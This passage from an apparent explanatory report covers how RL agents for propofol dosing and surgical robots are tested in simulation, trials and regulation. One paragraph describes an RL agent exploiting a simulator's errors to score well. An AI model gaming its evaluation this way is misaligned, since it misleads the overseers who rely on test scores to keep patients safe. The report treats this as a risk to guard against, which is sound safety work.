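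Developers can train an agent to minimize CVaR, the average loss over a chosen share of the worst cases, instead of the average loss over all cases. A smaller share makes the agent more cautious. At 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average, and at a very small share, the agent prepares almost only for the worst case. But CVaR includes only harms that are counted in the loss, and estimating it takes a lot of data. In a test on 1,000 simulated patients, the worst 1% is ten patients, and an event that happens to one patient in 10,000 would probably not be among those cases.

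### Searching a simulator for failures

Testers can simulate more patients, but estimating a risk of 1 in 10,000 to within about 10% takes a million runs. That many runs is feasible for a simulator that solves a few drug equations but difficult for one that has to calculate how tissue deforms. Testers can use far fewer runs if they steer the simulator toward dangerous situations.

*Importance sampling* does this by making dangerous cases common and then giving each one less weight. Earlier it served to reweight old patient records, whereas here the tester decides which cases to create. If *P*(*x*) is the assumed real probability of a case *x* and *Q*(*x*) is the probability with which the tester draws it, the estimated risk is

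(1/*n*) Σ *I*(*x*ᵢ) × *P*(*x*ᵢ)/*Q*(*x*ᵢ)

where *I* is 1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise. Suppose one patient in 1,000 is extremely sensitive to propofol, a tenth of these patients collapse, and nobody else does. The tester makes half of the simulated patients sensitive, so each of them gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 1,000 runs, about 50 patients collapse, and the estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary simulation would need about 526,000 runs to be as precise.

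*Adaptive stress testing*, developed for aircraft collision-avoidance software, uses RL to train a second agent that chooses disturbances for the agent under test, such as noise on the BIS, a painful stimulus or a pump delay. The second agent earns a large reward if the patient comes to harm and loses some reward for each improbable disturbance, so it learns to look for the most likely way the first agent could fail. The result is a particular sequence of events, not an estimate of the total risk.

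*Splitting* does estimate the risk, by dividing one rare event into several more common steps. For an agent in a simulator that models blood pressure, it could work as follows:

1. The tester chooses a series of pressures, say 65, 55, 45 and 35 mmHg, and counts 35 as the disaster.
2. The program runs 1,000 simulated operations. Suppose the pressure falls to 65 in 100 of them. The program saves the full state of the patient and the agent at each of those moments.
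3. It starts 1,000 new runs from the saved states, with fresh random disturbances, and counts how many reach 55.
4. It does the same from 55 to 45, and from 45 to 35.
5. It multiplies the four shares. If each is 10%, the risk is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

This takes 4,000 runs, in which ordinary simulation would probably have produced no disasters. Splitting works best when the danger builds up through events during the operation. If the cause is a fixed trait, such as a patient's sensitivity to propofol, all the copies of that patient share it, and the estimate depends on how many such patients happened to be in the first 1,000. Medical physicists already use a form of splitting to calculate radiation doses, in which the program divides a simulated particle heading for the patient into several with smaller weights. The same statistics apply to searching for a dosing agent's failures.

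A failure found this way is useful even if its estimated probability is wrong, because the developer can replay it, ask an anesthesiologist whether it could happen, and then change the agent. A search can also find combinations that nobody would think to test, such as a cough just after a syringe change while the BIS signal is poor. The search harms nobody, whereas deliberately provoking the same combination in a patient would be unethical.

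The estimated risk, however, depends on probabilities that the modeler supplied. In the importance-sampling example, if one patient in 200 were extremely sensitive instead of one in 1,000, the real risk would be 1 in 2,000, and no number of extra runs would reveal the mistake. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about self-driving cars. Engineers have used importance sampling to put a statistical confidence on a driving policy's safety, but they can't easily model the real distribution of conditions, and this can bias the result.

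The search also covers only mechanisms in the model. Major bleeding, abnormally slow heart rhythms and poor blood supply to the heart were the most common causes of cardiac arrest in the UK audit and accounted for about a third of cases. Moore's simulator includes none of them, so even an exhaustive search of it could not find an arrest caused by one.

### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

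For common outcomes, a small number of real trials can correct the simulator's mistakes. The method requires pairs, in which the tester runs the policy once in reality and once in a simulated copy of the same situation. Let *Y*ᵢ be the real score in pair *i* and *f*ᵢ the simulated one. With *n* pairs and *N* further simulated trials, whose scores are *g*ⱼ, the estimate is

(1/*N*) Σ *g*ⱼ + (1/*n*) Σ (*Y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ)

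The first term is the average simulated score, and the second corrects it by the average difference between reality and simulation. Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 50 real trials, 92% of their simulated copies, and 93% of 10,000 further simulated trials. The estimate is 93% + (80% − 92%) = 81%. The robot did a point worse on the 50 copies than on the larger set, so the 50 real situations were evidently slightly harder than usual, and the estimate is a point above 80% to account for this.

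The estimate is right on average however biased the simulator is, as long as the paired and additional cases come from the same population. The simulator's quality affects the variance:

Var = σ_f²/*N* + (σ_Y² + σ_f² − 2ρσ_Yσ_f)/*n*

σ_Y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores, and ρ is the correlation between the two scores in a pair. More simulation shrinks only the first term. If the two standard deviations are equal and *N* is very large, the variance is 2(1 − ρ)σ_Y²/*n*, which beats the σ_Y²/*n* from real trials alone only if ρ is above 0.5. A poor simulator therefore makes the estimate worse.

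The remedy is to give the simulator a weight λ, multiplying every simulated score by it. With unlimited simulation, the best weight is λ = ρσ_Y/σ_f, and the variance becomes

(1 − ρ²)σ_Y²/*n*

so *n* real trials are worth *n*/(1 − ρ²).

| Correlation within pairs | Worth of 50 real trials, unweighted | Worth of 50 real trials, best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 36 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 67 |
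| 0.7 | 83 | 98 |
| 0.9 | 250 | 263 |

A simulator with a correlation of 0.3 saves five trials, even if the developer runs it millions of times. One with a correlation of 0.9 saves more than 200. The figures in the last column are slightly too favorable to the simulator because the tester has to estimate the best weight from the same few pairs.

Badithela and colleagues tested an unweighted version, SureSim, on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items, and found modest savings in real trials. The policies had learned by imitation. For one policy, the correlation within pairs was 0.72. With 60 pairs and 700 further simulated trials, the 90% confidence interval for its average score narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16, which the team estimated saved over 25% of the real trials. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the saving was more than 20%.

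For the second policy, the benefit depended on one of the four starting positions, which was hard both in simulation and in reality. When the team left it out, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation no longer helped. The simulator had predicted that this position was hard, but not which objects would be difficult in the easy positions. The correlation depends on the cases in the test, so a developer can't measure it once and treat it as a fixed property of the simulator.

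Badithela and colleagues use intervals that hold for small samples, provided the cases all come from one population. They could not fully meet this condition because no large collection of real objects with matching computer models exists, so their additional simulated objects came largely from a digital library. The mismatch would be worse for an anesthesia developer whose real trials involved volunteers in their twenties and whose additional simulated patients were 75.

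The correction is also specific to one policy. In the retractor study by Wang and colleagues, the full policy's grasp rate was four percentage points lower on the robot than in simulation. Applying that correction to the version without an instrument mask would have predicted a rate of 84%, but the rate on the robot was 22%. Each substantial change to a policy therefore requires new real-world trials.

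### Learned video models as simulators

Surgical developers want a simulator that can reproduce thread, wet tissue and smoke without hand-written equations. In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025) trained a video model on recordings from the da Vinci Research Kit. Given an image and the robot's next 12 movements, the model generates the next 12 frames. The policy uses the last frame to generate more movements, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Another network then classifies the finished video as a success or a failure.

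The team compared six policies (three kinds of network, each at half and full training) on picking up a needle, handing it over, passing it through a practice pad and tying a knot. Each policy had ten real trials per task. Across tasks and policies, simulated and real success rates correlated at 0.756, but the simulated rates were on average 15 percentage points higher than the real ones. In some simulated videos, a needle snapped into a gripper that had missed it.

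Much of this overestimate depended on which videos the team used to train the model. When people scored the simulated videos, the success rates were 32.5 percentage points too high for the model trained only on successful attempts, and 14 points too high for the model also trained on failures. This matters for rare disasters because recordings of them are rare too. The team's second dataset, from gallbladder removal in dead pigs, contained successes and recoveries but no failures. On three tasks from that operation, the simulated robot succeeded in eight of nine trials and the real one in seven, but nine trials are too few to show whether the same bias was present.

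Gamazo Tejero, Zbinden and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA Cosmos-H-Dreams*, made a faster model that generates about 160 frames a second on one graphics card, so a surgeon or a policy can control it live. The faster model was somewhat less accurate. The overall correlation was 0.696, and the simulated success rates were 12 points too low on average instead of too high. Within tasks, the correlation was 0.67 for picking up the needle and 0.77 for passing it through the pad, but −0.39 for handing it over and −0.24 for tying a knot. The model sometimes generated a false shape for the thread where it crossed itself. Gamazo Tejero and colleagues conclude that the faster model can't yet replace the slower kind of evaluation for fine two-handed work.

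The overall correlation can be fairly high even when the simulator ranks policies wrongly within a task, because correctly simulating that knots are harder than pickups raises it. With six policies per task, the correlations for individual tasks are also imprecise, and even 0.77 could have arisen by chance. Both studies came from teams at NVIDIA, which built the models.

The 0.756 figure also can't be used in the formula for the worth of real trials, because it compares success rates across policies and the formula needs the correlation between individual trials. A simulator can rank policies well and still be poor at predicting which attempts will fail. Zbinden and colleagues started each simulated trial from the first image of a real one, so their design supplies suitable pairs for calculating the correlation between trials.

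Work on general-purpose robots suggests that ranking policies is the more realistic use of video models. *WorldEval* (2025) reports a strong correlation between a video model's results and more than 1,000 real trials. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) finds that predicted success rates don't always match real ones but still help developers compare policies. Choosing the better of two policies is valuable, but it doesn't show that either is safe. Video models also remain impractical for brute-force searches, even at the new speed of 160 frames a second. A 1,000-frame trial takes about six seconds at that speed, so a million trials would take one graphics card about ten weeks.

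### When the real trials contain no disaster

The paired correction fails for rare disasters, the events that matter most. Suppose an agent causes a disaster in 1 in 1,000 patients, but the simulator estimates the risk at 1 in 100,000. In 50 paired trials, there is a 95% chance that no real patient has a disaster, and the simulated copies almost certainly won't have one either. Every difference between real and simulated outcomes is then zero, so the correction is also zero and the estimate stays at 1 in 100,000, a hundred times too low.

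In most of the remaining cases, one of the 50 patients has a disaster and the estimate is 2%, which is 20 times too high. The estimate would be correct on average over many repetitions of the study, but a developer runs it once. The usual measure of uncertainty also fails, because 50 identical differences have a sample variance of zero, which makes the estimate look almost perfectly precise. Without some assumption about how the simulator handles rare cases, the real trials rule out only risks above 5.8%, the exact limit for 50 uneventful cases, even if the developer also simulates ten million patients.

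Researchers can get somewhat further by counting near misses. Soar and colleagues report severe bradycardia, a heart rate below 30 beats a minute, in 1 in 450 anesthetics, and cardiac arrest resulting from it in about 1 in 50,000. A randomized trial would need about 10,600 patients per group to detect a doubling of the near misses, compared with almost 1.2 million for a doubling of the arrests. These figures imply that about one episode in 110 led to an arrest, but the share varies by operation. In keyhole gynecological surgery, severe bradycardia occurred in 1 in 180 cases and needed chest compressions in 1 in 4,500, or about one episode in 25. Both shares also depend on how anesthesiologists respond when a heart slows. An agent that continued the infusion for another minute might cause no more episodes than they do, but more of those episodes might lead to arrest.

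## What do regulators accept simulated evidence for?

Regulators accept simulated evidence for narrow purposes, though a simulator can't show that disasters are rare. The strongest precedent comes from diabetes care. In 2008, the FDA accepted the UVA/Padova simulator, from the universities of Virginia and Padova, as a substitute for animal studies of insulin controllers.

### The simulator that replaced animal studies

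People with type 1 diabetes make too little insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An artificial pancreas reads a glucose sensor on the patient's body and sets the rate of an insulin pump. *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials* compares this to closed-loop propofol delivery, since both adjust a drug's dose based on a series of measurements. The most dangerous mistake is giving too much insulin, which can cause fatal hypoglycemia (low blood glucose).

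*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, 2009) described a system that combined virtual patients with models of two insulin pumps and of the errors that three commercial glucose sensors make. The patient equations model how glucose from a meal moves through the stomach and gut into the blood, and how insulin affects it. According to Visentin's doctoral thesis, the developers fitted these equations to data from 204 healthy people. The data included estimates of how fast glucose entered and left the blood, as well as the usual blood measurements. Without these estimates, a model could get both rates wrong and still match the glucose readings, because the errors can cancel out.

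The developers then adjusted the model's parameters to describe diabetes and drew 100 virtual adults at random from their joint distribution, which preserves the correlations between parameters seen in real people. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* describes 100 adolescents and 100 children made in the same way, but with different sensitivity to insulin. The virtual adults need between 21 and 98 units of insulin a day, according to slides by Cobelli (2022), one of the developers. To check the simulator, the team compared its rises and falls in glucose with those of people with type 1 diabetes during test meals, and Kovatchev reports that it represented them adequately.

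The acceptance was reasonable partly because a simulated study had to show only that a controller was ready for a short, closely watched human trial. It replaced an animal study, which is an uncertain guide to human glucose. The model was also based on unusually detailed human data. Glucose levels that are too high or too low harm patients directly, whereas the BIS is an indirect sign of unconsciousness. Propofol also has no antidote, while staff can give sugar to a patient who has received too much insulin.

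Developers could then ask the FDA for permission to run a first trial in a hospital research center without first testing the controller on animals. Visentin credits the simulator with greatly speeding up the approval of human trials, but it did not permit routine use. *Diabetes Technology* warns that good performance in simulation doesn't guarantee good performance in people, and limits the simulator's role to testing stability, testing extreme situations, and ruling out poor designs.

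The human trials proved necessary. Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014), in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces*, report that hypoglycemia, the most dangerous outcome, was much more frequent in later closed-loop trials than they had expected from the 2008 simulator. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, describe the revised version that the developers submitted to the FDA in 2013. The revision changed how the simulator models insulin's action when glucose is low and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. The trials exposed an error that simulating more patients with the 2008 equations would not have revealed, and they did so while volunteers were under observation and staff could treat them.

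The FDA's acceptance also doesn't extend to every program that resembles the original. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* describes an insulin controller that uses RL, tested on 20 virtual patients in Simglucose, an open-source reimplementation of UVA/Padova. The article cites FDA approval of the original as a sign that the simulator is reliable. But a developer who uses a copy has to show that it reproduces the original and specify which version, since the 2008 equations underestimate hypoglycemia. Frost's team used the same family of virtual patients to expose errors in record-based training, which is a sound research use but not the one the FDA accepted.

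### Should simulation replace more animal and human tests?

Some researchers want to go much further. *Toward trustworthy medical device in silico clinical trials* describes simulated trials that could reduce the number of human subjects or, in some cases, replace them completely. According to the paper, developers must first show that each part of the simulated trial is credible, including the part that translates short-term results into health outcomes. For a propofol agent, that part would be a model linking BIS control to awareness or recovery.

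Simulation's clearest advantage is that it can test extreme cases without hurting anyone. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* gives examples such as a sensor that drops out, a large calibration error and a meal the patient forgot to announce. UVA/Padova could simulate 24 hours of treatment in under two seconds, so a developer could try thousands of combinations in an afternoon.

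Modelers usually have the least data on extreme patients. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* (Parvinian, Pathmanathan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed simulated patients for closed-loop devices in critical care. It found that several teams had changed the parameters of an established blood pressure model to represent unusual drug sensitivity, but had rarely shown that the results were still physiologically realistic. A controller's success on these simulated patients is therefore weak evidence that it would work on real ones.

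Simulation also lets researchers test every controller on the same virtual patients. In a human trial, one controller may do better because it happened to get easier patients. Using identical patients removes that source of chance, which makes small differences between controllers easier to detect.

This is a benefit, but the comparison is fair only if the simulator's errors affect all the controllers equally. An RL agent that trained in the simulator has had millions of chances to exploit those errors, far more than a conventional controller with a few hand-tuned settings. If the set of virtual patients is public, developers can also keep adjusting their controllers until they do well on those particular patients. A regulator could reduce this problem by testing controllers on virtual patients that developers haven't seen.

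Supporters can also argue that animals are imperfect models. A pig's response to a drug may differ from a person's, and a small group of healthy young pigs won't resemble the range of people who need surgery. A simulator built on human data may predict the human response better, as the UVA/Padova simulator probably did for meals.

But an animal bleeds, breathes and reacts to surgery in ways that nobody may have thought to model, so it can reveal mechanisms that a simulation leaves out. Because an animal study and a simulation are therefore likely to be wrong in different ways, agreement between them is informative. Replacing the animal with a simulation makes most sense when the relevant human physiology is well measured and the next step is a closely supervised trial. It makes less sense for a surgical robot whose simulator lacks realistic bleeding.

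### How the FDA assesses a simulator's credibility

The FDA's 2024 webinar *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* explains November 2023 guidance of the same name on how manufacturers can justify relying on a model. The method builds on V&V 40, a 2018 verification and validation standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Verification checks that the software solves its equations correctly, and validation checks that those equations represent the real world well enough. The amount of evidence needed depends on how much harm a wrong model could do.

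1. The manufacturer states a precise question about the real world. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. For a metal implant, the question might be whether it resists fatigue fracture under the worst load anyone expects.
2. It states the *context of use*: what the model simulates, how its output will help answer the question, and what other evidence will contribute.
3. It judges the *model influence*, which is how much the answer depends on the simulation. Influence is high if simulation is the only evidence and lower if animal or clinical data also bear on the question.
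4. It judges the consequence of a wrong decision, taking into account both the severity of the harm and its probability. Together, influence and consequence determine the *model risk*.
5. It plans evidence in proportion to that risk. This can include software checks, comparisons with bench, animal or clinical data, and a comparison between the virtual population and a real one.
6. It collects the evidence and decides whether the model is adequate for that context of use.

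The FDA recommends that manufacturers discuss the plan with the agency before they carry it out. Under V&V 40, the work is divided into 13 factors, and the manufacturer sets a goal for each. One factor is the number of samples in a validation test, which has three levels: a single sample, several samples, and a statistically meaningful number. The comparison of AReS with ten patients would probably be at the middle level.

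The table applies the steps to a propofol agent. The ratings are illustrative, and an FDA reviewer might disagree with them.

| Step | Supervised first trial in healthy adults | Unsupervised use in surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can the agent hold a volunteer at a BIS target for an hour without causing a problem that the anesthesiologist can't manage? | Does the agent, acting alone, cause no more serious harm than an anesthesiologist would? |
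| Context of use | Simulation helps to choose the policy and its dose limit, alongside pump tests and existing data on propofol in volunteers | Simulation supplies most of the evidence on frail patients, bleeding and events too rare for trials |
| Model influence | Medium | High |
| Consequence of an error | Usually a spell of excessively deep anesthesia that the anesthesiologist treats | Serious injury or death, with nobody there to intervene |
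| Evidence needed | Software checks, predictions compared with volunteers whose data did not go into the model, and a virtual group about as varied as the real one | The same for every type of patient, plus evidence that the model is accurate during bleeding, drug interactions, faulty BIS readings and rare failures |

Moore's volunteer study resembles the middle column. Its weakest point was that its virtual patients turned out to be much too similar to one another. The trial wasn't a mistake, since an anesthesiologist was present and the volunteers were healthy, but this flaw would be a strong reason not to use the same virtual population to justify anything riskier.

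Developers want simulation to cover rare disasters because trials can't, but validating a simulator for these events requires data from them. More effort may not solve this problem. According to Parvinian and colleagues, when a model falls short, manufacturers can gather more evidence or reduce the risk by changing the model or its context of use. For the propofol agent, the practical change is to keep an anesthesiologist in the room.

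The FDA decides case by case how credible a model must be, and the manufacturer makes the first assessment of its own model's risk. This flexibility is hard to avoid in a framework that covers both metal implants and virtual patients, but two reviewers could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

The guidance also covers only models based on known physical or physiological principles, and the mechanistic parts of hybrid models. It excludes purely statistical and machine-learned models. NVIDIA's surgical video models and the random-forest patient simulator that Li's team built would therefore fall outside it. Moore's simulator would probably be partly covered, because it combines drug equations with a small neural network for the BIS. The FDA could still consider evidence from the excluded models, but their developers have less guidance to follow.

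Published practice fell well short of this standard when Parvinian and colleagues, all at the FDA, reviewed it. They found no clear link between what researchers used a simulated patient for and how thoroughly they had tested it. In most studies, researchers examined whether they could design a controller with a given model, but not whether they should. In one anesthesia study, the model seemed to stop matching a patient's data outside the periods used to fit it. In a better example, researchers used 16 virtual patients chosen to cover the range of drug sensitivity in 972 real ones. Even that covers only the kind of variation they had measured, and most anesthetic drug models leave out interactions with other drugs, according to the review.

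### What a closed-loop device needs besides simulation

The FDA's nonbinding guidance *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) applies more directly to dosing agents. It covers devices that measure something in the patient's body and automatically adjust treatment in response, and gives anesthetic delivery controlled by brain waves as an example. A robot that clips a blood vessel doesn't fit this definition, so surgical developers have to use the FDA's other guidance, including the draft of September 2026.

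The FDA says that the patient model used to evaluate a controller will generally be different from the one used to design it, and often more detailed. Using a different model would remove some of the circularity in the propofol studies. The agency also wants validation data that were not used to build the model.

In *hardware-in-the-loop* simulation, the actual pump and monitor connect to a virtual patient and run in real time. One interface measures what the pump delivers and passes it to the patient model, and another turns the model's output into a signal the monitor can read. This setup can expose delays that a purely virtual test leaves out. With realistic noise in the brain-wave signal, it might have revealed the oscillation that Moore's team found in its pilot volunteers. The interfaces also add delays, which testers have to measure.

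A controller also needs a *fallback mode* for when it can no longer work properly. If the sensor comes loose, for example, the pump might continue at a preset rate while the device alerts the clinician and displays recent doses and vital signs. Moore's agent was not equipped to handle a long loss of the BIS signal. It had a maximum infusion rate, but the FDA suggests manufacturers also consider limiting the total dose, including drug the patient has received but not yet responded to.

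Some hazards arise because the controller works well. If a patient bleeds slowly and becomes more sensitive to propofol, the agent keeps reducing the dose, so the BIS stays at 50 and no BIS alarm sounds. An anesthesiologist making each reduction by hand might have wondered why the patient needed so little. The FDA warns that automatic adjustment can hide deterioration in this way and recommends showing users both current and past doses.

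The FDA also wants evidence about the people supervising the device, who may trust it too much, pay less attention or lose practice at doing the job themselves. If safety depends on a user noticing a problem and stepping in, the manufacturer should provide test results showing that users can do this reliably. An anesthesiologist's presence isn't enough to show it. Virtual patients can help create the test scenarios, but the agency notes that some errors may appear only during real use.

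Animal tests remain useful for questions that analysis, bench tests and clinical studies can't answer. Manufacturers should justify the choice of animal and explain how its physiology differs from a person's. The FDA is willing to consider alternatives, so it might accept another simulator in place of animal tests, as it did with the UVA/Padova simulator.

The guidance gives RL developers fairly detailed advice about the pump, the alarms and the virtual patient, but few specifics about learned controllers. For these, it calls for manufacturers to describe the model, the training process and the data, and to explain how well the data represent the intended patients. Otherwise, it advises them to discuss their design and test plan with the agency.

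### Changing a policy after approval

A developer may want to retrain an agent after it reaches hospitals. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorize a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance for AI-enabled devices, a plan should include a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make changes that follow it without a new submission for each one.

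A plan for a propofol agent might allow retraining on a wider range of virtual patients while the inputs, dose limits and intended patients stay the same. Each new version would have to pass tests set out in advance. Adding control of remifentanil or extending the device to children would be a much bigger change and would probably need a new submission.

Retraining can change a policy's doses in states that hardly affect its average score, so a protocol that relied on simulated scores alone could approve an update as harmful as removing the instrument mask was in the retractor experiment. Tests with real equipment would catch some of these failures, but they would make each update slower and more expensive. An agent that kept learning during an operation would be even harder to control, because nobody could test the new policy before it dosed the patient.

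The device can also change even if its policy stays the same. If the BIS monitor's manufacturer updates the filtering software, the agent may receive the same signal later than before. The FDA recommends that device manufacturers have a process for detecting changes in other companies' components and checking whether the whole system still meets its specifications.

### Europe, animal testing and clearance

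European law is stricter about closed loops in one respect. The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts therapeutic devices in class III, the highest risk class, if they have a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines treatment, and it lists closed-loop systems as an example. A propofol agent that used the BIS to control a pump would very likely be in class III. Manufacturers of class III devices must carry out clinical investigations, with limited exceptions, and an independent organization called a notified body reviews their evidence. Simulation can support such an application but would not normally replace human data. An agent that only advises falls under a separate software rule, which sets its class according to the harm a wrong decision could cause.

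The EU's AI Act classifies AI in medical devices that need a notified body's review as high-risk and adds requirements for it, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed these requirements for medical devices to August 2, 2028. The postponement doesn't affect the Medical Device Regulation, so a manufacturer can't use it to delay providing clinical evidence.

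In April 2025, the US FDA announced a plan to phase out animal testing requirements for monoclonal antibodies and some other drugs, with computer models among the replacements. The plan shows growing interest in simulation, but it concerns the safety of new drugs. Propofol's toxicity is already well known, and the open question about a propofol agent is whether it doses safely.

As of October 2026, there is no public sign that the FDA has cleared an RL-trained device to dose anesthetics or operate autonomously. Zarei and Torgerson's survey of anesthesia and Shahid's review of surgical robotics found such agents almost entirely in research. It is hard to be certain, because the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices doesn't record how manufacturers trained their algorithms, and a company could use RL to tune part of a product without advertising it.

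## What should come between the simulator and routine use?

After an agent has done well in simulation, its developer can still find many of its faults before a patient depends on it. The stages below expose people to the agent gradually. A stage is only useful if a bad result would stop the agent, so the developer should decide beforehand what counts as a bad result.

| Stage | A result that should send the agent back | What remains untested |
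|---|---|---|
| Real pump or robot with a simulated patient | Swings around the target, or missed movements, once real delays and noise are present | Anything the simulated patient lacks |
| Bench or animal test | Torn tissue, or a fall in blood pressure that the simulator didn't predict | Human anatomy, illness and drug responses |
| Silent trial | Misread or missing inputs, or frequent recommendations outside the dose limits | The effects of the agent's own doses |
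| Advice to clinicians | Clinicians follow unsafe advice, or ignore most of the advice | What happens when nobody filters the agent's choices |
| Supervised control in selected patients | Frequent interventions, or interventions that come too late | Frailer patients and rare events |
| Randomized trial | Worse outcomes than with usual care | Harms too rare for the trial |
| Monitored routine use | A rise in interventions, near misses or complications | The cause of the rise, unless there is a comparison group |

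The advice stage suits some agents better than others. An agent that sets the propofol rate every five seconds makes 2,880 decisions in a four-hour operation, and nobody can approve each one. The developer could have the agent suggest a rate every few minutes, but clinicians would then be testing a slower policy than the one that will eventually control the pump.

Surgery already has a staged evaluation scheme called IDEAL (Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term study). *Health technology assessment of surgical robots* (2025) explains why the usual evaluation path for drugs suits surgery poorly. Results depend on the surgeon's skill, developers keep changing a device after its first uses, and surgeons or patients may have preferences too strong for randomization. *No frugal innovation without frugal evaluation* describes IDEAL's stages. Stage 1 is first use in a few people.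 In stage 2a, developers refine the device in a small selected group, and stage 2b uses larger groups to determine who should receive it. Stage 3 is a randomized trial, and stage 4 is long-term monitoring.

Marcus, Ramirez and Khan (2024), in *The IDEAL framework for surgical robotics*, adapted the scheme to robots. According to *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a 2026 white paper, they recommend examining a robot's AI components separately and then testing it in silico and on simulators before the first patient. This preclinical work is stage 0. *Intraoperative Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Robotic Surgery* reviewed 129 studies published up to May 2022 and classed them all as stage 0. The Hong Kong pig experiment and the gallbladder robot that Kim and colleagues tested came later but are also at stage 0.

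A large amount of training doesn't move an agent up the scale. *From scanner to scalpel* (2026) points out that an algorithm may have learned from millions of past observations and still have no evidence from live clinical use. The same is true of an agent with 50 million practice episodes.

Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) published DECIDE-AI, a checklist for reporting the first live studies, in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. It has 27 items, which 151 experts from 18 countries helped to choose. The guideline counts clinicians as study participants alongside patients, because the same system may work differently with an experienced user and a new one. It makes a comparison group optional at this stage and permits changes to the system during the study if the team makes them safely and reports them. An RL developer should make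 such changes carefully, because each retrained policy needs testing again. Vasey and colleagues also warn that following the checklist is no sign of a study's quality, and they wrote it for systems that support clinicians rather than replace them.

### What a silent trial can find

In a silent trial, a program receives live data from current patients, but clinicians don't see its output and nobody acts on it. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The program, which did not use RL, predicted from ultrasound images which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. It had an AUC of 0.90 on held-back images from the original dataset.

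In the silent trial, between August and December 2020, the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. The program classed all 523 kidneys as needing surgery. The team noticed that the new patients were younger and that the affected side differed, but adjusting for both raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the new images were PNG files, while the original ones were JPEGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to about 0.85.

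The team then retrained the program on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial, with an AUC of 0.91. This was a fairer test of the repair, which the team had worked out using the first trial's data. The program was still far from ready to make decisions alone, since it wrongly flagged nearly half of the kidneys that didn't need surgery. But the team had found a total failure before it could influence any child's care.

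A dosing agent could fail for equally mundane reasons. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) recommends using the silent stage to measure delays, missing data and how often patients fall outside the range a program is equipped to handle. Timing would be a particular concern for agents trained on records. In the review by Frost and colleagues, 43 of 50 offline RL studies rearranged their records into regular time steps, so a silent trial might be the first time such an agent received readings as they arrive.

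A silent trial can also test the simulator. The developer enters the doses the anesthesiologist actually gives, uses the patient model to predict the BIS over the next few minutes, and compares the prediction with the monitor's reading. Large errors in frail patients would be a good reason not to trust the agent's simulated scores for them.

Like the test of Schamberg's agent on nine recorded operations, however, a silent trial can't show what the agent's own doses would do. Suppose the patient is in state *s*, the anesthesiologist gives dose *a*, and the agent would have given *b*. The next state in the data comes from

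*P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*)

while the agent's performance depends on

*P*(*s′* | *s*, *b*)

When a clinician controls dosing, the trial measures how patients do on the clinician's doses. This matches how they would do on the agent's doses only when the doses are the same. Enrolling 10,000 more patients improves the estimate of outcomes on the clinician's doses but gives no direct information about outcomes on the agent's. The rule of three can put an upper bound on how often the agent recommends an extreme dose while a clinician is in control, but not on how often the agent's doses would harm patients.

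*AI as an intervention* (2025) suggests that silent trials measure a short-term outcome related to the outcome of interest. This works for a program that predicts kidney surgery, because the prediction can be compared with what happens later. With a dosing agent, however, the later outcome results from the clinician's dose rather than the one the agent recommended.

The AI Clinician, the RL agent for sepsis, has moved along this path. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* set out a study in four intensive care units to check whether the software ran reliably in real time. In the first stage, according to Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, off-duty clinicians reviewed batches of patient data with the agent's output. The second stage puts the agent on bedside computers. Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* says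 that clinicians are shown recommendations to assess acceptability and technical feasibility before any clinical trial. The team doesn't appear to have published results from the bedside stage, and neither stage is designed to show whether the agent improves survival.

Silent trials also vary a good deal in quality. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a July 2026 review, reports that studies use inconsistent terms for them and that no formal guidance exists.

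### Does a supervising clinician make thinner evidence acceptable?

Supervision is a serious argument for letting an agent treat patients on less evidence. Anesthesiologists already override infusion pumps when the pump's drug model is wrong for the patient. They are in the room throughout and can stop the infusion and treat the patient at any moment. A hard limit on the dose restricts what the agent can do before they notice a mistake. On this view, the agent and the anesthesiologist have to be safe together, which is possible even if the agent makes mistakes.

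How much this helps depends on how many dangerous decisions the clinician catches. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, measured this with 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and a vasopressor for the next hour. For each patient, they then saw a recommendation that they believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had written. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two were unsafe because the doses were far too high or too low. Finally, the physicians said whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically.

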